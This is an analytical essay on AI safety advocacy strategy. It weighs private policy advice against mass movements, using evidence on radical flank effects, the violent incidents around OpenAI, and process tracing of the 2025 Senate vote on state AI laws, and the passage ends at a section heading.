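Private expert advice worked unusually well in 2023. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht traces Britain's AI Safety Institute and the first AI Safety Summit to repeated meetings between prominent safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it, and the experts who did could recommend policies at the same time. By early 2025, when Leicht was writing, politicians knew more about AI but overestimated how much they knew. Their aides could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly disputed Californian AI safety bill.

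| Gain | Legal basis | What happened next | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | President's signature | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | No longer in force |
| UK institute, 2023 | Ministers' decision | Survived a change of government | Well funded, but relies on companies' cooperation |
| US institute, 2023 | Executive branch decision | Lost two directors and stopped publishing | Still tests models, with no permanent head |
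| AI Act's rules for the most advanced models | EU law | Kept to their timetable | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | EU law | The EU postponed them | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The executive order lasted less than fifteen months. It had required leading developers to share safety test results with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Part of the gain was never secure, because the Biden administration proposed detailed reporting rules but didn't finalise them, as ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI* notes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" for companies.

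The American institute survived the repeal but has much less money than the British one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer adds a government loan, which brings the American total to $15 million and the ratio to nearly six to one. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one.

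The administration has since renamed the American institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political pressure will alter the institute's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

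The EU's delays have done less damage to safety advocates' work than the executive order's repeal. In June 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment, education and policing. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027 to comply, and those built into products have until August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, dismissed the changes as mostly cosmetic and argued that they only gave the EU more time (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

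The duties that matter most to people worried about existential risk took effect on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce rules that require developers of the most advanced models to address large-scale risks, including loss of control. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release.

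The effect of these rules depends on whether the Commission is willing to penalise companies. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), SaferAI and other groups publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early. But it has reason to hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

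### Would voters have protected these gains?

Leicht blames the reversals on a lack of political support. AI safety had no constituency and was not part of any party's platform. Republicans attacked it because they associated it with the Democrats, who didn't care enough to defend it. It also required too much money and political capital for the two parties to agree on it quietly. In Leicht's account, Democrats barely reacted when Vice President Vance disowned the safety agenda at the Paris summit in February 2025.

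This is a plausible explanation for the executive order, but the order was also very easy to undo. A president can revoke an order alone, while changing the AI Act took the Commission, Parliament and member states about seven months. Parliament passed the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Campaigns with many voters behind them usually aim for laws, and insiders often settle for orders and appointments, so a simple comparison of the two doesn't separate the effect of public support from that of legal form. The climate law that followed the Big Ask had both public support and the legal force of a statute, and it has survived several changes of government.

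The British and American AI safety institutes both began as executive decisions, without a mass movement behind them. The British institute survived the Conservatives' defeat in 2024 and kept its influence under Labour, while the American one lost influence under a hostile president. So something insiders win can last without organised voters if each new government finds it useful. If a government doesn't, a statute would help protect it, and voters who would notice the loss might too.

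In the summer of 2026, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to make the American institute permanent by statute, with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the president's science adviser agreed at a hearing that it needed more money. Obernolte cited the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed the same week. Alarm over the breach and the institute's usefulness had won it support from both parties, but neither chamber had yet passed the bill.

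Charbel accepts that access to the executive can disappear on election day. France elects a new president in spring 2027 and Emmanuel Macron can't stand again, so the two or three people CeSIA most needs to brief may all leave office together. Charbel also concedes that if the United States refuses to cooperate until the end of 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. When one reader replied that this sounded like a reason for a more flexible strategy, Charbel answered that people with access to the White House should make using it a priority.

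In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser to the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, treats changes in political interest as inevitable and suggests drafting regulations now for a time when governments want them. Insiders would then lose less when a hostile government takes over, because the drafts would be ready for the next government.

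### What insiders leave unsaid

Insiders may soften their message to keep officials listening. Charbel describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten civil society organisations. Most had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and all privately took catastrophic risk seriously. Yet they named no specific risk in the final text, not even cyberattacks. They wanted the submission to gain them access to officials, and feared that senior officials who disagreed about one risk would stop reading.

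CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, argued for naming the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. At other times it had softened its message. It removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, and cut a detailed explanation of them from the red lines campaign's FAQ. Charbel now regards both as mistakes.

CeSIA also searched the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. About 7% raised concerns related to loss of control, but only around ten (0.7%) discussed human extinction, permanent disempowerment or something similar. Charbel interprets this as a sign of self-censorship. The figures can't show how much self-censorship there is, because most of these organisations work on other problems and may not fear these outcomes. The joint submission is better evidence because Charbel knew what its signatories believed, but it is only one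 case.

Insiders have reasonable arguments for caution. Charbel still thinks it can make sense to avoid the bluntest warning in a first meeting, especially if the official can adopt a useful measure without believing in catastrophe. An official might support incident reporting, for instance, because it also helps with ordinary failures. But an official who adopts a measure without understanding why it matters will struggle to defend it when it becomes inconvenient. Organisations that don't want to name the risks themselves could invite researchers who will.

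Whittlestone suggests looking for policies that reduce AI risks and also serve a government's other aims, such as better preparation for cyberattacks on infrastructure, but warns against getting safety policies adopted under false pretences. Leicht doubts that relabelling would work anyway, because officials would soon recognise the same agenda under the name "AI security". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also changed the work, announcing that the institute would not focus on bias or free speech.

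### Checking work that nobody sees

A commenter who works in the same French policy circles as Charbel argued that a campaigner who publishes a bad letter may learn from other people's criticism, whereas nobody outside the office sees a bad private memo. Since only three or four officials matter, one poor adviser could make them less willing to listen to anyone on the subject, and other advisers might never learn why. The commenter also thought that advisers who want to stay welcome avoid raising anything new, and so slow policy down.

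Charbel had already answered a milder version of this criticism, saying that the useful assistant is patient in order to avoid such damage and that CeSIA takes advice from people with more political experience. He also warns that advisers who never say what they believe risk becoming sycophants. These precautions are sensible, but they all depend on the adviser's own judgement. The commenter wanted insiders to give officials their full reasoning, so that officials would trust them for being right and not for providing political cover.

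Secrecy also makes it hard to know what insiders have achieved. To credit an adviser with a change, an outsider would need to know that the text changed, that the adviser asked for the change, and that officials wouldn't have made it anyway. For the Hiroshima threshold question, published documents show that the text changed, but there is only Charbel's word for the request, and no public evidence settles whether officials would have made the change anyway. Charbel also believes that CeSIA was the first organisation to give private presentations on loss of control at three major international institutions, but will name the institutions only in private.

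Officials may not want to reveal that an outside group supplied their wording, and an adviser who reveals it may not be invited back. Failed attempts to influence policy are even less likely to become public, so the known cases are mostly successes described by people who took part. A commenter thought Charbel's essay gave CeSIA too much credit, and Charbel then added a note that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms where the decisions it listed were made.

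Since individual credit is so uncertain, Charbel suggests measuring the total effect of advocacy. By mid-2026, 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Charbel reports that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, but this can't be true of the whole period. At that rate, the number would have grown about 150-fold in 40 months, whereas growth from, say, five to 39 is about eightfold. Either the rise was recent or the doubling time is much longer. Even an accurate count would reflect the combined effects of private briefings, public campaigns and alarming news.

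The same difficulty affects research on the AI industry, which does far more inside work than safety groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In 2025 it counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on EU digital policy, more than the European Parliament's 720 members.

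These figures measure access and spending, not results. Technology companies lobbied Brussels to loosen the AI Act, according to media reports cited in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, and the EU postponed some of the Act's rules. The Commission said it did so because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The standards were late, so the number of meetings can't show how much of the delay was due to lobbying.

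## How outside pressure helps or harms the insiders

Charbel accepts that outside pressure may have created many of the opportunities that private advisers later used. Campaigners go further and argue that each strategy depends on the other. Their critics think a loud movement will make advisers lose the trust they rely on.

### Moyer's four roles

PauseAI bases its view on Bill Moyer, an American activist who argued in a 2001 book that lasting movements need people in four roles at the same time. In Moyer's scheme, a movement tends to stall if nobody fills one of the roles or if one crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes apply it to AI safety like this:

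| Role | What people in it do | Who fills it in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and treat worry about it as normal | The concerned public, including experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and people who explain the risk |
| Change agent | Organise citizens and win over the majority | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | ControlAI, MIRI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |

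Da Rui and Fournes accept that a movement needs rebels but do not want PauseAI to be seen as one, though many people would class it that way because it organises protests. They say it protests to show how many serious people support it, and that it tries to look mainstream while doing so. They refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence or to use tactics that would undermine PauseAI's aims.

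Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme "a practitioner's heuristic, not a law". It is useful for dividing up work, but it hasn't been tested, and testing it would be hard because almost any large movement, including one that failed, has members who fit each description.

Radical groups could help moderate ones in at least two ways. One is by giving them bargaining power. In Elmore's example from animal advocacy, a food company signs a moderate group's pledge so that a more radical group won't campaign against it. This can work even if the public hates the radical group. Radicals may also change how people see moderates, and researchers have studied this effect more because they can measure it in a survey.

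### What radicals do to support for moderates

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term radical flank effect for the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme groups have on its moderate ones. Extreme groups can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they can lead people to judge the whole movement by its worst members. Haines studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that radical activity helped the moderates, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). But donations can't show whether the radical activity or the moderates' gains came first, since radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics because a moderate group is already getting the attention and the money.

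*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that its members blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The group's goal also varied, from better farm conditions to an end to all human use of animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated their support for it.

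In the first experiment, support for the peaceful group averaged 5.25 among people who had just read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the others. In the second, on climate groups, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both gaps are about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radicals would support the moderates more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if reading about radicals made no difference. In the first experiment, extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the peaceful group gained.

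Giving the radical group a radical goal made no clear difference to support for the peaceful group. This casts some doubt on Elmore's other argument from animal advocacy, that radical demands make moderate ones look mild, although the experiment measured support for a group and not for its demands. On this evidence, Stop AI's padlocks might help PauseAI a little, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban probably wouldn't. Even the padlocks might not help, because radical tactics raised support for the peaceful group by 0.42 points when the radicals had a moderate goal, but by only 0.05 when they had a radical one, as Stop AI does. The difference between those two figures may be due to chance.

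The best-known case outside the laboratory is Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab's summary, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*. That is about 37 people in a sample of this size. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth.

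The study had no comparison group because the whole country could hear about the blockade. Support for climate policies rose over the same period, but Social Change Lab thinks this was probably due to COP27, the UN climate summit held that month, which might have helped Friends of the Earth too. The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is better evidence, but anyone who began following climate news for another reason would have heard more about both groups. The study also found signs of polarisation. Among people who had felt little connection to moderate climate groups, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to turn against climate policies. A moderate group could gain supporters from a radical group's protests and still find its policies harder to pass.

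Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, was very unpopular and declared that its direct action had failed. Yet Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, and the lab's Cathy Rogers told Transformer that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rising gas prices that winter also gave politicians good reason to care about insulation, so it's hard to know how much credit the roadblocks deserve.

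Feinberg's experiments found that extreme tactics often hurt the cause as well as the activists. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that more recent work by Nylund and colleagues found harm to the activists but no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement. They studied 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. If half of the British sample read about each kind of tactic, the study would probably miss an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. The results therefore make a large backlash against the movement unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

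### Can people tell the groups apart?

Simpson and colleagues gave the two groups different names and described them one after the other, and they acknowledge that this easy contrast may have favoured the moderates. They add that a movement's opponents can cancel or even reverse the benefit by linking moderates to radicals in the public's mind.

Wasow's results for the 1960s fit this explanation. White voters who were angry about riots had no way to vote against the rioters, so some voted against the Democrats, the party they associated with civil rights. In the experiments, participants could reject the radicals and still support the moderates, so peaceful groups gained from the contrast.

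AI protest groups are hard to tell apart. PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race have similar names, and PauseAI and PauseAI US share one despite having fallen out. Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, were both previously involved in PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. PauseAI US now vets protest signs for anything that might suggest violence, even a picture of blood, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. These rules help reporters and police at a protest tell the groups apart, but they are less helpful to someone who sees only a headline.

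An official who has dealt with Charbel of CeSIA for two years already knows the difference between CeSIA and Stop AI. Established advisers may therefore be fairly safe from guilt by association, while a newcomer asking for a first meeting is more exposed.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht opposes a mass movement for AI safety, while agreeing that a radical flank can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate. Leicht thinks the public would not separate them in this case, because few people know the arguments for AI safety. Protests would be the first thing many people learned about it, and opponents would use every mistake against the whole field. Leicht compares this with the damage to AI safety from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, who had been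 a prominent donor to related causes.

Protests can do more harm to insiders when the same donors fund both protests and policy research, because an opponent can present the two as one operation. Leicht reported that senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking AI safety money and dismissing advice they could trace to the field's major funders. PauseAI has such a link, since its largest single funder, the Future of Life Institute, also does policy work.

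Leicht argues that building a movement could make existing public support count for less. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had led conservative opposition to the ban, and Leicht thinks they succeeded because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If AI safety funders had spent the previous year organising conservatives, supporters of the ban could have called the opposition astroturfing, a funded and directed campaign presented as spontaneous public feeling.

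The argument depends on what politicians infer from a pile of letters. In Leicht's example, a politician doesn't much want the votes of 5,000 campaigners, but takes them as a sign of a wider public mood. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the mood exists. If it does, she has an 80% chance of receiving the letters, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. Once they arrive, the chance that the mood exists is

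(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

Now suppose she learns that a well-funded group can produce such letters whatever the public thinks, so the chance of her receiving them is 90% if the mood exists and 60% if it doesn't. The same calculation then gives only a 27% chance that the mood exists. The letters are therefore much weaker evidence than before.

John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for the general public, angrily asked in a comment how Leicht dared to suggest that ordinary people had no right to an opinion on the subject. Sherman argued that people trust their neighbours more than experts. Leicht replied that public engagement was fine, but objected to "building and incubating" it strategically. Leicht added that if public concern is as strong as Sherman believes, nobody needs to build a movement.

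I find it hard to separate grassroots campaigning from astroturfing. Concern about AI is widespread but very few people act on it, so somebody has to organise them, and organisers need money. The Tea Party had wealthy national backers, and its opponents called it astroturf, but Madestam and colleagues found that its rallies still changed votes in Congress. PauseAI says openly that it recruits, trains and coordinates its supporters. As long as it stays open about this, it isn't astroturfing, though opponents can still accuse it of that.

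Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First raised a more practical objection, telling Transformer for *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the constituencies that turn up will shape the result. Da Rui and Fournes similarly argue that worried people who find no peaceful organisation may turn to hostile ones, which could make concern about AI safety "socially radioactive". Leicht's alternative is narrow organisations, each with its own constituency, such as young people, workers or artists. The model is Encode, which combined its youth following with a campaign for laws on child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to discredit as fronts for AI safety, but they have less reason to fight for a treaty.

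### Threats and violence

*OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025) reproduces WIRED's report and the groups' statements on an incident two months after Leicht's essay. On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after receiving information that someone linked to Stop AI wanted to hurt employees. Police had taken an emergency call about a man making threats near the offices. According to Goldman, callers said Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" there.

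According to Stop AI, Kirchner had assaulted a member that week for refusing him access to the group's funds, and had renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, told the police it feared he might be dangerous, and warned the major AI companies, though it knew of no specific threat. No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations.

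In the second incident, at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he threw the bomb, then hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the document also discussed "our impending extinction".

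Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges that include two counts of attempted murder, to which he has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, and in July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). News reports quoted the US attorney as promising to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, but the Justice Department's statement made this conditional on evidence that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

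His known links to the campaign groups are slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, but he held no role and attended no events. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both accounts come from groups with a strong interest in distancing themselves from him, but the Justice Department's summary of the case doesn't allege that any organisation was involved. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. It doesn't connect her to any campaign group.

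Other attacks that week had no known connection to the firebombing suspect. Police arrested two people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the firebombing, then released them while they investigated. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* describes a reported shooting three days before the firebombing, in which someone fired into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note saying "no data centers". Data centres are a much more ordinary grievance than extinction, so apocalyptic warnings can't be the only source of violence over AI.

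PauseAI condemned the firebombing and banned Moreno-Gama from its server. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might need them. The head of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Stop AI said that it had removed both of its founders in 2025 for what it called provocative statements about violence. These responses follow da Rui and Fournes' rule that a movement must publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence, because it can undo an association with violence only if it acts fast.

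Critics also wanted the groups to change their message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had made a similar argument about Kirchner. PauseAI replies that peaceful movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something useful to do and someone to urge restraint. Neither side has much evidence. Moreno-Gama had found a peaceful group long before the attack but never took part in its work, so his case shows only that finding such a group isn't enough. *Transformer* notes that decades of dire warnings about the climate have led to few attacks on oil executives, which suggests that such warnings rarely make people violent.

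Explicitly violent language is easier to judge. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when clips emerged in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the race. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. A group can avoid this kind of language and still warn about extinction.

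### Have events borne Leicht out?

Leicht was right that opponents would blame the whole field. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible" and said such ideas "have consequences". Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI alignment researcher, publicly objected to lumping all critics together, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Elmore was on the way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and ended up answering reporters' questions about a man Elmore had no reason to think was closely involved with PauseAI US.

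There is much less evidence that moderates lost influence as a result. No survey seems to have measured support for AI regulation just before and just after either incident, and the political record is only rough evidence. In the months after the firebombing, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did, a House committee unanimously backed the American AI safety institute, and more than 70 British lawmakers asked for a ban on superintelligence.

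But the Hugging Face breach in July pushed hard in the same direction and could have hidden any damage. The period between April and July is more informative. Anthropic's essay dates from then, which suggests that the field's standing had not collapsed. ControlAI's list of British signatories hardly grew after early May, but this is weak evidence of harm because British politicians had no obvious reason to blame ControlAI for an attack in California.

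Doug McAdam, the sociologist who studied Freedom Summer, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that the AI movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe. The movement was gaining visibility, but there is no evidence that the firebombing helped it. Wasow's findings on riots are a reason to expect violence to hurt it, particularly if the violence spreads.

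Insiders can also lose influence through associations unrelated to protesters. The White House removed Collin Burns from the American institute because he had worked for Anthropic.

Events have done more to weaken the astroturfing argument. Da Rui and Fournes report that parts of the industry portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. AI safety funders didn't create that opposition, so avoiding movement-building does not protect against the accusation. Voters sided with those opponents in nearly every local ballot measure on data centres on 3 November 2026, Political Wire reported. Politicians may doubt whether letters reflect real public feeling, but they have much less reason to doubt a ballot result. Leicht's argument is stronger for a pause, because there has never been such a vote on one and politicians still have to guess how much voters care.

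### One lasting demand or several smaller ones

Leicht also doubts that a mass movement can ask for the right things. Useful AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement built in 2023 around a limit at GPT-4's level, or at 10^25 training operations, would now have an unworkable demand, and its members might see any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but there is no similar way to count a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent wins may make things worse, for example if a company stops releasing its most powerful models but keeps using them internally.

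Da Rui and Fournes answer that people can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and need one clear demand. They describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would back a better means if one appeared. It is uncertain whether their members would follow. PauseAI has dropped the GPT-4 limit from its headline demand without an obvious revolt, but the new demand is still for a pause. A real test would be a switch to a quite different demand, such as allowing training but restricting what companies may do with the results.

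One of Leicht's readers thought that changing demands needn't weaken a movement. Many who campaigned for Brexit later regrouped behind the same leader, who told them that elites had thwarted it. A movement for a pause could likewise keep expanding its goals and blame AI elites for each failure. The reader admitted that this seldom produces good policy, so the example supports Leicht's argument at least as much as PauseAI's.

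Charbel prefers measures that could pass soon, such as transparency rules and mandatory incident reports, and thinks outsiders sometimes neglect them in favour of a moratorium. A small law can reduce some risk now, and legislators can revise it as they learn more. But Leicht, who also prefers modest policy, concedes that transparency and whistleblower protection won't draw large crowds to a protest. If that is right, a protest movement can't simply campaign for the measures insiders prefer.

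A clear demand also makes it harder for politicians to pass something popular and useless and claim to have responded, a problem that Leicht raises. They can do this when they hear only that people want AI regulation, but less easily when the demand is for a pause, because anyone can see that a transparency law isn't a pause. The drawback is that supporters may treat a useful law as a defeat, leaving the politicians who passed it with little reward.

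The groups already combine large and small demands. ControlAI collected signatures for binding regulation before it asked for a ban, and PauseAI UK looked for sponsors for an amendment on reporting cyberattacks while marching for a pause. The Big Ask combined both in one demand. Campaigners could repeat its call for a binding climate law for years, but the law that Parliament passed in 2008 set up an independent committee to advise on emissions limits and let ministers tighten the targets. In 2019, the target for 2050 was raised from an 80% cut to net zero. PauseAI's proposed treaty has a similar design, since an international agency would decide which training runs to approve. Campaigners could keep asking for the agency while experts revised the limits it enforced.

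## Tracing the influence of campaigns on actual decisions

After a law passes or a company changes course, several groups can usually point to a letter, march or briefing they organized in the months before. Finding out which of these efforts mattered, if any, requires looking closely at the decision itself.

### How to test a claim of influence

Political scientists use process tracing to study whether a campaign influenced a decision. They list the possible explanations for the decision, work out what evidence each would lead them to expect, and look for evidence that fits one better than the others. They first check the order of events, because a march can't have caused a decision that ministers made the week before. They then check whether the decision-makers' actions matched their stated reasons. Politicians tend to give flattering reasons in public, so a private message or a sudden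 reversal often reveals more. Finally, the researchers look for other causes that could have produced the same decision and estimate what would have happened without the campaign.

Evidence is useful only if it would be surprising were the claim false. Suppose a legislature rejects a bill the week after a march against it. If the march caused the defeat, it must have come first. But campaigners tend to march when a vote is near, so there might be an 80% chance of seeing that order even if no legislator noticed them. The rule for updating is

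odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the campaign mattered ÷ chance if it didn't).

A 20% initial chance that the march mattered is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. The order of events multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and so raises the chance only to 24%. A private email in which a legislator credits the march might be ten times as likely to exist if the march mattered as if it didn't, and would raise the chance from 20% to 71%. Most public evidence about AI campaigns, including the evidence about PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind, is of the weaker kind.

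### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version, published on 5 June, linked the ban to $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Supporters argued that differing state laws were holding back American companies competing with China. Opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy.

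Over the last weekend of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban, agreed a compromise with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety. By the end of Monday she was sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban altogether, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 at about 4.30 on Tuesday morning, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports.

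The margin makes the campaign look more persuasive than it was. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reports that the ban had lost virtually all its support before the vote, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Once the ban was sure to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. The amendment to remove it needed only 51 votes. Democrats and their allies had 47, so they needed four Republicans. Susan Collins sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, and Josh Hawley had already promised to fight the ban. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise, opponents would have needed two Republicans besides Collins and Hawley.

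Blackburn's reversal is the most informative event in the case, because so little else changed between Sunday and Monday. She said that states were the ones protecting children and entertainers, according to PBS. She had good reason to care about both, since Tennessee has a large music industry and a 2024 law against AI imitations of performers' voices, and she was about to run for governor. But all of this was already true on Sunday, when she accepted the deal, so it explains why she was open to persuasion but not why she changed her mind overnight.

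The reaction to the deal did change. *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* describes a day of furious backlash from the populist right, driven mainly by Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis. Child-safety arguments came from Democrats too. Senator Maria Cantwell said the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", IAPP reports. State officials had been complaining for weeks, which helps explain why the ban was already in trouble by the weekend. The conservative revolt fits the timing of the collapse best, though Blackburn hasn't confirmed that it influenced her.

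The influence of AI safety groups is harder to judge. Leicht thinks PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. He was arguing against building a safety movement at the time, and his argument is stronger if the opposition was spontaneous. But he is probably right about PauseAI, because every documented step can be explained without it. Other safety groups belonged to the wider alliance against the ban, which Leicht calls "almost impossibly broad" in *The Flood*, with members from the Democratic mainstream to the populist right. Nobody has shown that these groups' work swayed any of the four Republicans.

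Such an alliance may be better at stopping laws than at passing them. In 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have created federal safety rules for frontier AI and strengthened the government's AI testing institute. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but doubted that it would have passed anyway, because the unions, child-safety groups and populists in the alliance would never have traded state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI.

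The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, a step that didn't need the Senate's approval.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

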